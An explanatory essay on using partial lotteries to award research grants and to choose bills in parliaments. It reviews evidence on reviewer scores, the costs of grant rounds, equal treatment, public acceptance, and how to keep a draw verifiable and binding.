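The draw itself treats men and women alike, so any effect must come from who applies and how reviewers judge the applicants who are drawn. Luebber and colleagues think a short outline is less of a risk for people with insecure jobs or little free time. But the earlier rule was a race to apply, which may have put off the same people, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of replacing an ordinary review. The researchers also tested only for an increase, and the differences among winners would not have been significant at the usual 5 percent level in a test for a change in either direction.

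Luebber and colleagues estimate that the lottery made the 2024 round 68 percent cheaper. Applicants and their collaborators reported spending about 11 hours on an outline and 72 on a full proposal. Including the time of reviewers and staff, the round cost €4.19 million. It would have cost an estimated €13.13 million if everyone had gone straight to a full proposal, or 26 percent of the €50 million the foundation had to give away. The higher figure depends on how many applicants said they would have written a full proposal without a lottery. Reviewing the outlines and inviting only the best would also have saved most of the writing, but it would have required reading 5,792 outlines.

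The British Academy's lottery also seems to have attracted new applicants. After four rounds, the academy's chief executive said that many more scholars from ethnic minorities were applying and winning, according to Times Higher Education's *Grants awarded by lottery popular with minority, junior scholars* (2025). The British Academy's *‘Promising’ results from first year of innovative grant awarding trial* says that an analysis of how the grants turned out will follow once the trial is over.

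A draw after review, as in New Zealand and Austria, still requires everyone to write a full application. In Gross and Bergstrom's model, applicants put less work into an application when a lottery replaces a ranking. Most applicants surveyed so far have reported no such change. In a survey of New Zealand applicants that Vingre and colleagues cite, 69 percent said the lottery hadn't changed their approach to the application and 75 percent said it hadn't changed the time they spent. In Austria, most applicants also said the lottery had made no difference, but many couldn't have responded to it, because only 60 percent of winners and 48 percent of unsuccessful applicants knew about it when they applied.

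The effect may appear after a loss instead. The Austrian fund lets applicants who lose the draw resubmit their proposals the next year. Of those who did, 41 percent made no changes or only superficial ones, and 10 percent revised extensively. Applicants learn nothing about a proposal's weaknesses from losing a draw, so they have little reason to rewrite it.

### How much a ranking adds

A funder that draws lots among the proposals that score above a threshold gives up many of the best projects if the scores separate those proposals well, but almost nothing if the scores barely separate them.

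Most of the evidence comes from grants that funders had already accepted. Wang reviews several such studies.

| Grants studied | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 6,873 grants from the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute | Do scores predict a paper in the top tenth by citations? | Hardly better than chance |
| 1,492 cardiovascular grants from the same institute | Do better scores go with more citations? | No steady relation |
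| 227 projects that a biological-sciences funder accepted from 2,063 applications | Do better scores go with more citations? | Moderate correlation, with wide variation |
| 165 grants below the institute's usual funding line and 458 above it | Do those above the line have more citation impact per dollar? | No clear difference |

In the largest of these studies, the area under the curve was 0.52. This means that if someone picks at random one grant that led to a top paper and one that didn't, the successful one has the better score 52 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance.

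Economists Danielle Li and Leila Agha reached a more favorable conclusion in 2015. They studied more than 130,000 grants from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and found that a score one standard deviation worse was associated with 15 percent fewer citations, even after they adjusted for the researcher's past record. In 2016, Ferric Fang, Anthony Bowen and Arturo Casadevall reanalyzed the data for only the grants that had scored in the best 20 percent, the range in which the NIH now has to choose. They concluded that scores in that range predicted productivity poorly.

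Both findings can be right, because scores may distinguish a good proposal from a mediocre one without distinguishing between two good ones. If so, how much quality a lottery gives up depends on how wide a range of scores its pool covers.

Suppose 40 proposals are good enough to fund and a funder can support 20. On Li and Agha's estimate, if the scores in this pool vary as much as those in their data, the 20 highest-scoring proposals would receive about 12 percent more citations than an average proposal in the pool, and a lottery would forgo that gain. Suppose also that four of the 40 would lead to a top paper, and that scores predict this no better than in the study of 6,873 grants. A lottery would then fund two of the four on average, and a strict ranking about 2.1. Drawing from a narrow pool of excellent proposals therefore loses little, but it also protects less, because selection pressure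 rises as the pool shrinks.

Studies of accepted grants probably make scores look less useful than they are. They leave out the low-scoring proposals, so they can't show whether reviewers were right to reject them. Officials do fund some proposals below the line, but for special reasons, so these aren't typical of the rest. The 165 grants in the last row of the table are more informative because they were funded when a government stimulus program briefly relaxed the limit, although the institute still chose which ones to fund.

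Wang's data on conference papers avoid part of this problem because rejected papers can still appear elsewhere and collect citations. Ranking the rejected papers by average score beat a random draw at all four budgets Wang tried. It also beat the golden-ticket ranking, by 7.75 percentile points of later citations, when there were places for a tenth of the usual number of accepted papers. The panel's average was therefore informative even among rejected papers. But this lottery had no quality bar, so it lost more relative to ranking than a funder's lottery would. Reviewers may also find it easier to judge a finished paper than a plan. Wang could verify later citations for only 70 percent of the rejected papers.

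### Disagreement among reviewers

Supporters of lotteries often point out that a proposal's chance of funding depends heavily on who happens to review it. In an Australian study that Wang cites, 59 percent of 620 funded grants would sometimes have missed out with a different sample of reviewers, and only 9 percent of all 2,705 applications would have been funded every time. In another competition, the top-ranked proposal would have missed the funding line between 9 and 35 percent of the time, depending on which two reviewers it got. A bypass is meant to protect clear winners from the lottery, so it is hard to justify when there are too few reviewers to identify them reliably.

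Larger panels can produce more reliable average scores. In the Swiss fellowship round that Heyard and colleagues analyzed, the correlation between two members' scores for the same proposal ranged from 0.31 to 0.50 across panels, which they classify as poor to fair. But the social-science panel, with a correlation of 0.4, had 14 members. If the members' errors were independent, the average scores of two such panels would correlate at about 0.9.

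However, reviewers' errors aren't always independent. When two Finnish panels judged the same proposals, their agreement was only 0.23 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Adding reviewers doesn't correct a blind spot they all share, such as one that would lead them to approve a proposal like the aquifer bill.

### The case against grant lotteries

The most common objection is that a lottery will reject a brilliant idea. This applies especially to the German scheme, because its draw eliminated 91 percent of eligible outlines before any expert had judged them. Sören Krach, who co-wrote the study, acknowledged in Times Higher Education that a funder that draws 500 of 5,000 applications may miss some great ideas. Luebber responded by asking whether any other system does better, since reviewers tend to prefer safe, incremental work and there is hardly any data on the question.

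That is a fair answer to someone who assumes that peer review finds the brilliant ideas, but it doesn't show that a lottery finds as many. If 20 grants are drawn among 40 good proposals, the best proposal has a 50% chance of being funded. A panel with even a little insight will give it a better chance on average.

The same problem affects the argument that funders already run a lottery. Fang and Casadevall, quoted by Heyard and colleagues, called the present system "in essence a lottery without the benefits of being random". In their 2016 reply, Casadevall and Fang add that experts predict success little better than random selection does. But a score that is mostly noise can still contain some information, which is useful when averaged over many grants. A lottery gives up that information, so it has to offer enough in return, such as less work or less bias.

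Casadevall and Fang think bias is perhaps the best argument for a lottery, and they mention evidence that the NIH's awards disadvantaged women. A draw removes bias from the step it replaces, but not from the review that decides who enters, and, as CoARA warns, it does nothing for people who never apply. A small draw can also underrepresent a group by chance. If two in five fundable applicants are women and a funder draws ten winners, it will pick two women or fewer about one time in six.

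Some of Vingre and colleagues' interviewees said that applicants improve their proposals by revising them after review, and that a lottery makes review matter less. The Austrian resubmissions give this some support, although a proposal already good enough to fund may not need much revision. Others objected that drawing lots is an irresponsible way to spend public money. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* raises a similar worry, that giving peer review less weight could damage public trust in research funding.

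### Were the top-scoring proposals overrated?

None of these evaluations measured whether the top-scoring proposals deserved their scores. The closest comparison is in *Funding mechanisms as incentive systems*, which found that the Volkswagen Foundation's jury-selected and lottery-selected projects did not differ in the number of publications or patent applications.

The jury's favorites should have done better than the other fundable proposals if they were much stronger, and worse if the jury had badly overrated them. The result gives some reason to think that the foundation gained little from the bypass. But with 15 to 20 grants of each kind in a round, the comparison could easily miss a moderate difference in either direction. Publications and patents are also only proxies, since a project could produce plenty of both and still have a serious flaw that reviewers had overlooked.

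The Austrian fund could make the same comparison, since it knows which of its 107 winners were favorites. Vingre and colleagues compare the two groups only on how risky the applicants thought their ideas were.

The way funders design lotteries makes the question hard to answer. When all the fundable proposals enter the draw, reviewers typically remove the weak ones without ranking the rest, as *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* explains, so there may be no top scores to check. When reviewers do pick out the best, the funder usually exempts those from the draw. Funders had other aims in any case. *Where next for partial randomisation of research funding?* (Stafford, Rombach and colleagues, 2024) cites a study that found fairness was their strongest motive. Their other motives included breaking deadlocks on panels and supporting less cautious research.

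A funder could answer the question by running a trial with one change to a scheme like the British Academy's. Reviewers would score every acceptable proposal, and the funder would record the scores but not use them in the draw. If no proposal could bypass the draw, the winners would be a fair sample of the pool at every level of score. Years later, experts who knew neither the scores nor the applicants would judge what each project had achieved, including any harm or wasted effort that the original reviewers hadn't considered.

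The trial would have to check whether projects with the highest scores did worse than projects with somewhat lower ones. Finding that the top-scoring projects fell short of their scores would not be enough, because random error produces that result even when the ranking is right. If results kept improving all the way up the ranking, the funder could go back to choosing by rank without losing anything. If results leveled off, a draw among projects near the top would not make them worse. The funder would have found the problem that a quantilizer is meant to limit only if results declined at the highest scores.

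The trial would have to be large. In the Austrian data, the average citation score, adjusted for field and year, is about 1.6, with a standard deviation of about 3. With that much variation, a trial would need about 1,800 funded projects to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a half-point difference in citation score between projects in the top fifth of review scores and the rest. At its present size, 1000 Ideas would take more than 80 years to fund that many. The British Academy, which made 244 awards in its latest announcement, would need seven to eight rounds of that size, though a large hidden loss is rarely possible with a £10,000 humanities grant.

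## Drawing public policies by lot: parliaments, law and public acceptance

The parliaments of New Zealand, the United Kingdom and Canada already draw lots to decide which members can put a bill before the house, which then votes on each bill as usual. The draw weakens party leaders' control of the agenda, but it doesn't decide which of several acceptable laws takes effect. A government that quantilized would instead approve several bills first and then draw one to become law.

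### Draws that set the agenda

In New Zealand, any member of Parliament who isn't a minister can draft a bill and enter it in a ballot, which officials draw from a biscuit tin. According to New Zealand Parliament's *Proposed Members' Bills*, the House gives these bills priority every second Wednesday and keeps at least eight of them waiting for a first reading. When a place opens, a draw fills it. 1News' *Politics in a biscuit tin* (2026) reported that about 90 bills were in the ballot in May 2026 and that each member could enter only one at a time. Before 1992, bills went on the list in the order the clerk received them.

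The End of Life Choice Bill won one of four places in a ballot in June 2017, according to Scoop's *Members' Bill Ballot 8.6.17* (2017). The Independent reports that this bill and an earlier one on same-sex marriage became law after their sponsors campaigned for other members' support. Party leaders often avoid subjects like these, but the ballot brought both before parliament.

A bill can also skip the ballot if at least 61 members who aren't ministers declare their support. Parliament normally has 120 seats, so 61 is a majority. Like a funder's bypass, this exception could let a popular bill, such as the aquifer bill, avoid the draw.

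British MPs enter only their names in the ballot and choose a subject for their bill after they are drawn. In 2023, 415 entered and a deputy speaker drew 20, according to UK Parliament's *Private Members' Bill ballot* (2023). Each had a 4.8 percent chance of being drawn and a 1.7 percent chance of being among the top seven, who get a full day of debate. UK Parliament's *Commons briefing note 7 private members bills ballot* tells those near the top to expect a very large number of approaches from people and organizations suggesting bills.

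A draw of names limits what any one member can do, but it doesn't limit the chances of any one proposal, because a group with an attractive bill needs to persuade only one of the 20 winners. New Zealand's ballot does limit a proposal's chances, because members must draft their bills before the draw.

Canada's House of Commons draws the names of all its members at the start of a Parliament and sets aside ministers and others who can't take part. The first 30 eligible members with a bill or motion ready go onto the list for debate, and the clerk adds 15 more when only 15 items remain, according to the House's *Private Members' Business*. When the House drew bills instead of names, members found they could improve their odds by entering several. Party whips then limited how many of the first 50 bills drawn could belong to one member.

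A draw before the vote can limit selection pressure, as the German funder's draw before peer review does. Suppose New Zealand drew eight of 90 bills and then passed the one with the best forecast. The bill with the best forecast of the 90 would pass 9 percent of the time. But this protection works only if every bill has to go through the draw. Government bills, which take up most of Parliament's time, don't, so ministers who wanted the aquifer bill would introduce it themselves.

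Parliament's vote also still decides whether a bill passes. The BBC's *Private Members Bill ballot* explains that a British private member's bill has little chance without broad cross-party support, and that the government has many ways to block one it dislikes.

### What researchers have learned from Canada's draw

Because chance determines the order in which Canadian members of Parliament can make proposals, researchers can compare members who got a turn with those who didn't. Loewen, Koop and colleagues (2014), in *A Natural Experiment in Proposal Power and Electoral Success*, compared them in the first two Parliaments to use the lottery. Among members of the governing party, those who won the right to make a proposal gained 2.73 percentage points more of the vote at the next election than those who didn't, while opposition members gained nothing from winning.

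The result didn't hold when Green and Sevi (2022), in *The effects of proposal power on incumbents’ vote share*, added four later Parliaments, for a total of 1,266 cases in which a member ran for reelection. Winning a turn now brought an estimated 0.6 points, with a 95 percent interval from −0.4 to 1.6, and only 0.06 points for members of the governing party. The extra benefit to the governing party appeared in both original Parliaments but in none of the later four. Green and Sevi find the new result less puzzling than the first, since Canadians vote mainly for parties.

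The experiment measures how winning the draw affects a politician's career. It doesn't show whether the draw led to better or worse laws than party leaders would have chosen, because nobody measured what the laws achieved, and the losers' proposals never came to a vote.

In Green and Sevi's data, the house adopted 63 percent of the proposals from governing-party members and 23 percent of those from the opposition, so much of the selection took place after the draw. In a long Parliament, the draw excludes few members and mostly decides the order in which they get a turn. About 85 percent of eligible members got a turn in the Parliament of 2011 to 2015, compared with 23 percent in that of 2019 to 2021.

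### Equal chances and unequal results

Drawing lots among bills that a legislature has already approved would make the final choice random. When Manski proposes random choice for regulators, people often object that similar cases should get the same treatment. He replies that equal treatment can mean equal chances or equal outcomes. Two firms with indistinguishable applications have the same chance of a permit before a draw, but only one has a permit after it.

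Democracies usually aim for equality of results. People with the same income and deductions owe the same tax, and Americans understand the constitutional guarantee of equal protection to mean that everyone lives under the same laws, rather than having an equal chance of living under different ones. But governments also choose people at random for tax audits, airport screening and jury service, and they have used lotteries for military service, immigration visas and places at popular schools. Manski acknowledges that none of these lotteries arose from uncertainty about which policy was best, but he takes them as evidence that people will sometimes accept equal chances with unequal results.

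Unequal treatment is less of a problem when a government draws a national law by lot than when it draws permits. If it enacts one of ten bills this way, the winning law applies to everyone. Only the bills' sponsors get unequal results, and they had no right to see their bills enacted. The objection is stronger if the government applies a policy in only some districts, because people in the others go without it. Manski's regret rule works best for policies that can be split this way, so its best applications are also the most open to this objection.

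In the United States, a losing applicant might sue under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets people harmed by a federal agency's decision ask a judge to review it. The judge must set aside any action that is "arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion". A firm that lost a draw could point to an identical application that the agency approved. Manski thinks a random approval could look arbitrary to a judge who considers it in isolation, even if it is part of a sensible plan for the whole group. He also cites the legal scholar Adrian Vermeule, who doubts that judges can reliably identify arbitrary decisions when the facts are uncertain.

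An agency that drew lots would probably be safer in court if Congress had told it to do so, because judges who review an agency's decision are supposed to take the underlying statute as given, constitutional questions aside. The Act doesn't apply to Congress itself, so a law chosen by lot in Congress would not have to meet this test, though both chambers would still have to pass it.

Chance already affects some approvals with little controversy. Manski points out that the Food and Drug Administration judges new drugs by trials that randomly assign patients to treatments, so a different assignment could have led to a different decision. People may find this easier to accept because chance affects the evidence and officials can still give a reason for their decision.

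### Giving reasons for a law drawn by lot

If a government picks one of ten bills at random, nobody can explain why that bill won. In *Is Random Selection a Cure for the Ills of Electoral Representation?*, Landa and Pevnick discuss the philosopher Cristina Lafont's similar objection to lawmaking by randomly chosen citizens. She argues that the rest of the public would have no sense of whether such laws rest on "reasons that they can reasonably accept". Landa and Pevnick themselves worry that voters would have to defer to people they can't remove from office. A draw among bills leaves elections in place, so voters could still punish politicians who let bad bills into the draw, though those politicians would find it easier to blame a bad result on luck.

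The usual reply is that a government can still give reasons for which bills enter the lottery. It can explain why each of the ten is good enough and why it doesn't trust its ranking of them. In Elster's terms, reason enters at an earlier stage of the decision. He calls it an addiction to reason when people keep looking for reasons instead of drawing lots, as when a court in a custody dispute goes on looking for evidence about the parents until the search has done the child more harm than a better decision could undo. He also argues that rejected applicants have a right to equal concern and respect, which a lottery doesn't violate, but no right to a finely tuned evaluation.

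Elster's argument is strongest when the options are tied or impossible to compare. He mentions a proposal by the legal scholar Bruce Ackerman to draw lots when voting doesn't identify a winner because one majority prefers A to B, another B to C, and a third C to A.

Unlike a lottery between tied options, a quantilizer draws from options that the government has ranked, so the government may adopt the seventh bill when everyone can see that six others had better forecasts. Elster considers a teacher who marks one in ten A papers down to a B at random, so that the other B students feel less bad about their grades. Students who knew that a correct ranking existed would demand their correct grades, and Elster thinks such a lottery would be unacceptable. The sponsors of the top six bills would react similarly. The government's best answer is that its ranking, unlike the teacher's, may be least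 reliable at the top. It would have to persuade people of this before the draw, because afterward the argument would sound like an excuse.

Elster does accept some lotteries even when one option clearly ranks higher. One citizen may be better qualified for office than another, but more dangerous if certain of getting the job, because they would have time to plan how to exploit it or to make deals with people offering bribes. Drawing lots between the two may then be better than appointing the more qualified one. The same reasoning applies to bills if sponsors would design them to exploit the index when they know that the top score wins.

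A law drawn by lot would be hardest to defend if it turned out badly. Elster quotes a hypothetical from a game theory textbook in which Congress investigates a military commander who chose a ruinous strategy by throwing dice. He comments that the public cares about success, and not much about whether the choice was rational when it was made. A government could therefore lose the next election over a law it drew, even if it showed that its rule for choosing was sound.

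Elster's survey of past lotteries suggests that people accept them more readily for assigning duties and burdens than for allocating scarce goods. The most common examples are the selection of jurors and soldiers. He also finds lotteries more common in democracies than elsewhere, although modern democracies strongly prefer elections.

### What applicants and reviewers think

The University of Leeds used a partial lottery in 2023 to award small grants for improving its research culture. Six of the 26 new applications met all six criteria and won outright. Another six met five criteria and entered a draw for the remaining money, which was enough for only one of them. Davies and Ingram, in *Sceptics and champions*, asked the people involved whether they were convinced by the reasons for trying a lottery, "e.g. reduction of human bias, efficiency, provision of feedback, innovation of processes".

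| Group | Not at all | Somewhat | Mostly | Totally | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants (12 of 31 answered) | 4 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Reviewers (7 of 14 answered) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Moderators (6 answers from 5 people) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 |

The question lists possible benefits and no drawbacks, which may have encouraged favorable answers. The moderators also belonged to the team that ran the scheme. Applicants were the least convinced, even though six of the 12 surveyed had won grants. Four others had been rejected on quality, so the survey included at most two of the five applicants who lost in the draw and had the most reason to complain.

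Three applicants said the lottery had made them more reluctant to apply, and seven said it hadn't influenced them. The questionnaire would not have reached anyone who decided not to apply because of the lottery. At the British Academy, by contrast, applications rose by 32 percent when the lottery began, according to Davies and Ingram. Some researchers may dislike a lottery but still enter one if they think their odds have improved.

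One Leeds applicant wrote that funders should be able to justify their decisions instead of leaving them to chance. A reviewer called it "really dissatisfying and wrong" that the proposals with the most merit had lost to others that were merely good enough. Goldberg and colleagues' condition of ex post validity is meant to prevent such results when one proposal is clearly better. Another respondent, by contrast, worried that letting the top scorers skip the draw could reward skill at writing applications over good ideas, which is close to the argument for quantilizing.

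These views come from a few researchers and concern grants of at most £50,000. Voters would have more at stake in a national law, and most would have no proposal of their own in the draw.

### Fixing the bar in advance

Anyone who can change the qualifying threshold after seeing the bills can change the bills' chances of being drawn. If ten bills qualify at a forecast gain of 1.5 points and only three at 2 points, raising the threshold from 1.5 to 2 increases the top bill's chance from 10 to 33 percent, which would give its sponsors a reason to argue for the higher threshold.

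Reviewers can also change the standard for entering the draw without meaning to. One reviewer at Leeds, when unsure about a score, hoped that some bids would still get a chance through the draw. Another knew that each extra proposal in the draw would lower the others' chances. It would help if reviewers judged each proposal against fixed criteria without knowing how many others had qualified.

The rules for the best proposals need the same care. Davies and Ingram (2023) report in *A partially randomised approach to internal funding allocation* that proposals meeting all six criteria were supposed to enter a draw, and avoided it only because there was enough money to fund them all. The later article describes them as funded automatically. Both versions give the same result for that year, but with less money the first would have put the strongest proposals through a lottery and the second would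 have exempted them.

### Making the draw verifiable

Poor mixing or a faulty list of entries can bias even an honest draw. In the American draft lottery of 1940, officials drew from serial numbers 1 to 9,000, and none of the first 2,400 draws fell between 300 and 600. Elster cites a calculation that chance would produce this less than once in 10⁴¹ lotteries. The cause was poor mixing, which also biased the draft lottery of 1970. A jury lottery in Atlantic City used a list of about 180,000 names for 130,000 people, which gave many residents twice the normal chance of selection.

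People can't usually tell whether a draw was fair by looking at its result, so they need to be able to check the procedure. Elster describes experiments in which people expected random results to look irregular and underestimated how often perfectly even ones occur. In Canada, the clerk gives at least 48 hours' notice of the draw, and members can attend. UK Parliament's *Private Members’ Bill ballot to be drawn on 19th May* (2022) announced that an official would draw numbered balls on a live stream. New Zealand publishes a numbered list of the bills along with the winners.

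A computer can shuffle a list properly, but the process is harder to watch than a physical draw. Leeds used a short script to put six project numbers in random order and recorded an explanation of how it worked. One applicant, who had read only the guidance sent out beforehand, still wondered what "model" the university was using, how it had been trained and whether it was biased.

### Ruling out a second draw

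Leeds planned to check whether the draw had favored already privileged groups and to run it again if so. The check raised no concerns, and the university kept the first result. The motive was fair, but anyone who can order a new draw has partial control over the outcome. Suppose a government draws from ten bills and can redraw once if its favorite doesn't come up. The favorite's chance rises from 10 to 19 percent, and with unlimited redraws it is certain to win. The favorite is likely to be the bill with the highest forecast, so unlimited redraws would usually give the same result as choosing the top-ranked bill without a lottery.

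An institution that wants a balanced result can specify the balance in its rule before the draw. Elster gives the example of a hospital with ten kidneys for 20 patients, half of them old and half young. The hospital first allots two kidneys to the old patients and eight to the young, then draws lots within each group. A funder could reserve places in the same way, although this would not have helped Leeds, which had only one place to give.

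In Canada, officials hold a new draw during a Parliament only when fewer than 15 eligible names remain. The government can't get a new order of names by ending the session early. In 2020 the Speaker confirmed that the existing list would stand for the rest of that Parliament, according to a transcript on openparliament.ca.

A legislature choosing among approved bills would find it harder to bind itself. If members voted again after the draw, they could reject the winner. They could avoid this by passing one law that contains all ten alternatives and provides that only the one drawn takes effect. But a later majority could repeal that law and pass its favorite. Even without a repeal, the losing sponsors could reenter their bills the next year. A bill with a 10 percent chance each year has a 52 percent chance of winning at least once in seven years. Making losing bills wait several years before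 reentering would slow this down, but it would also delay the good ones.
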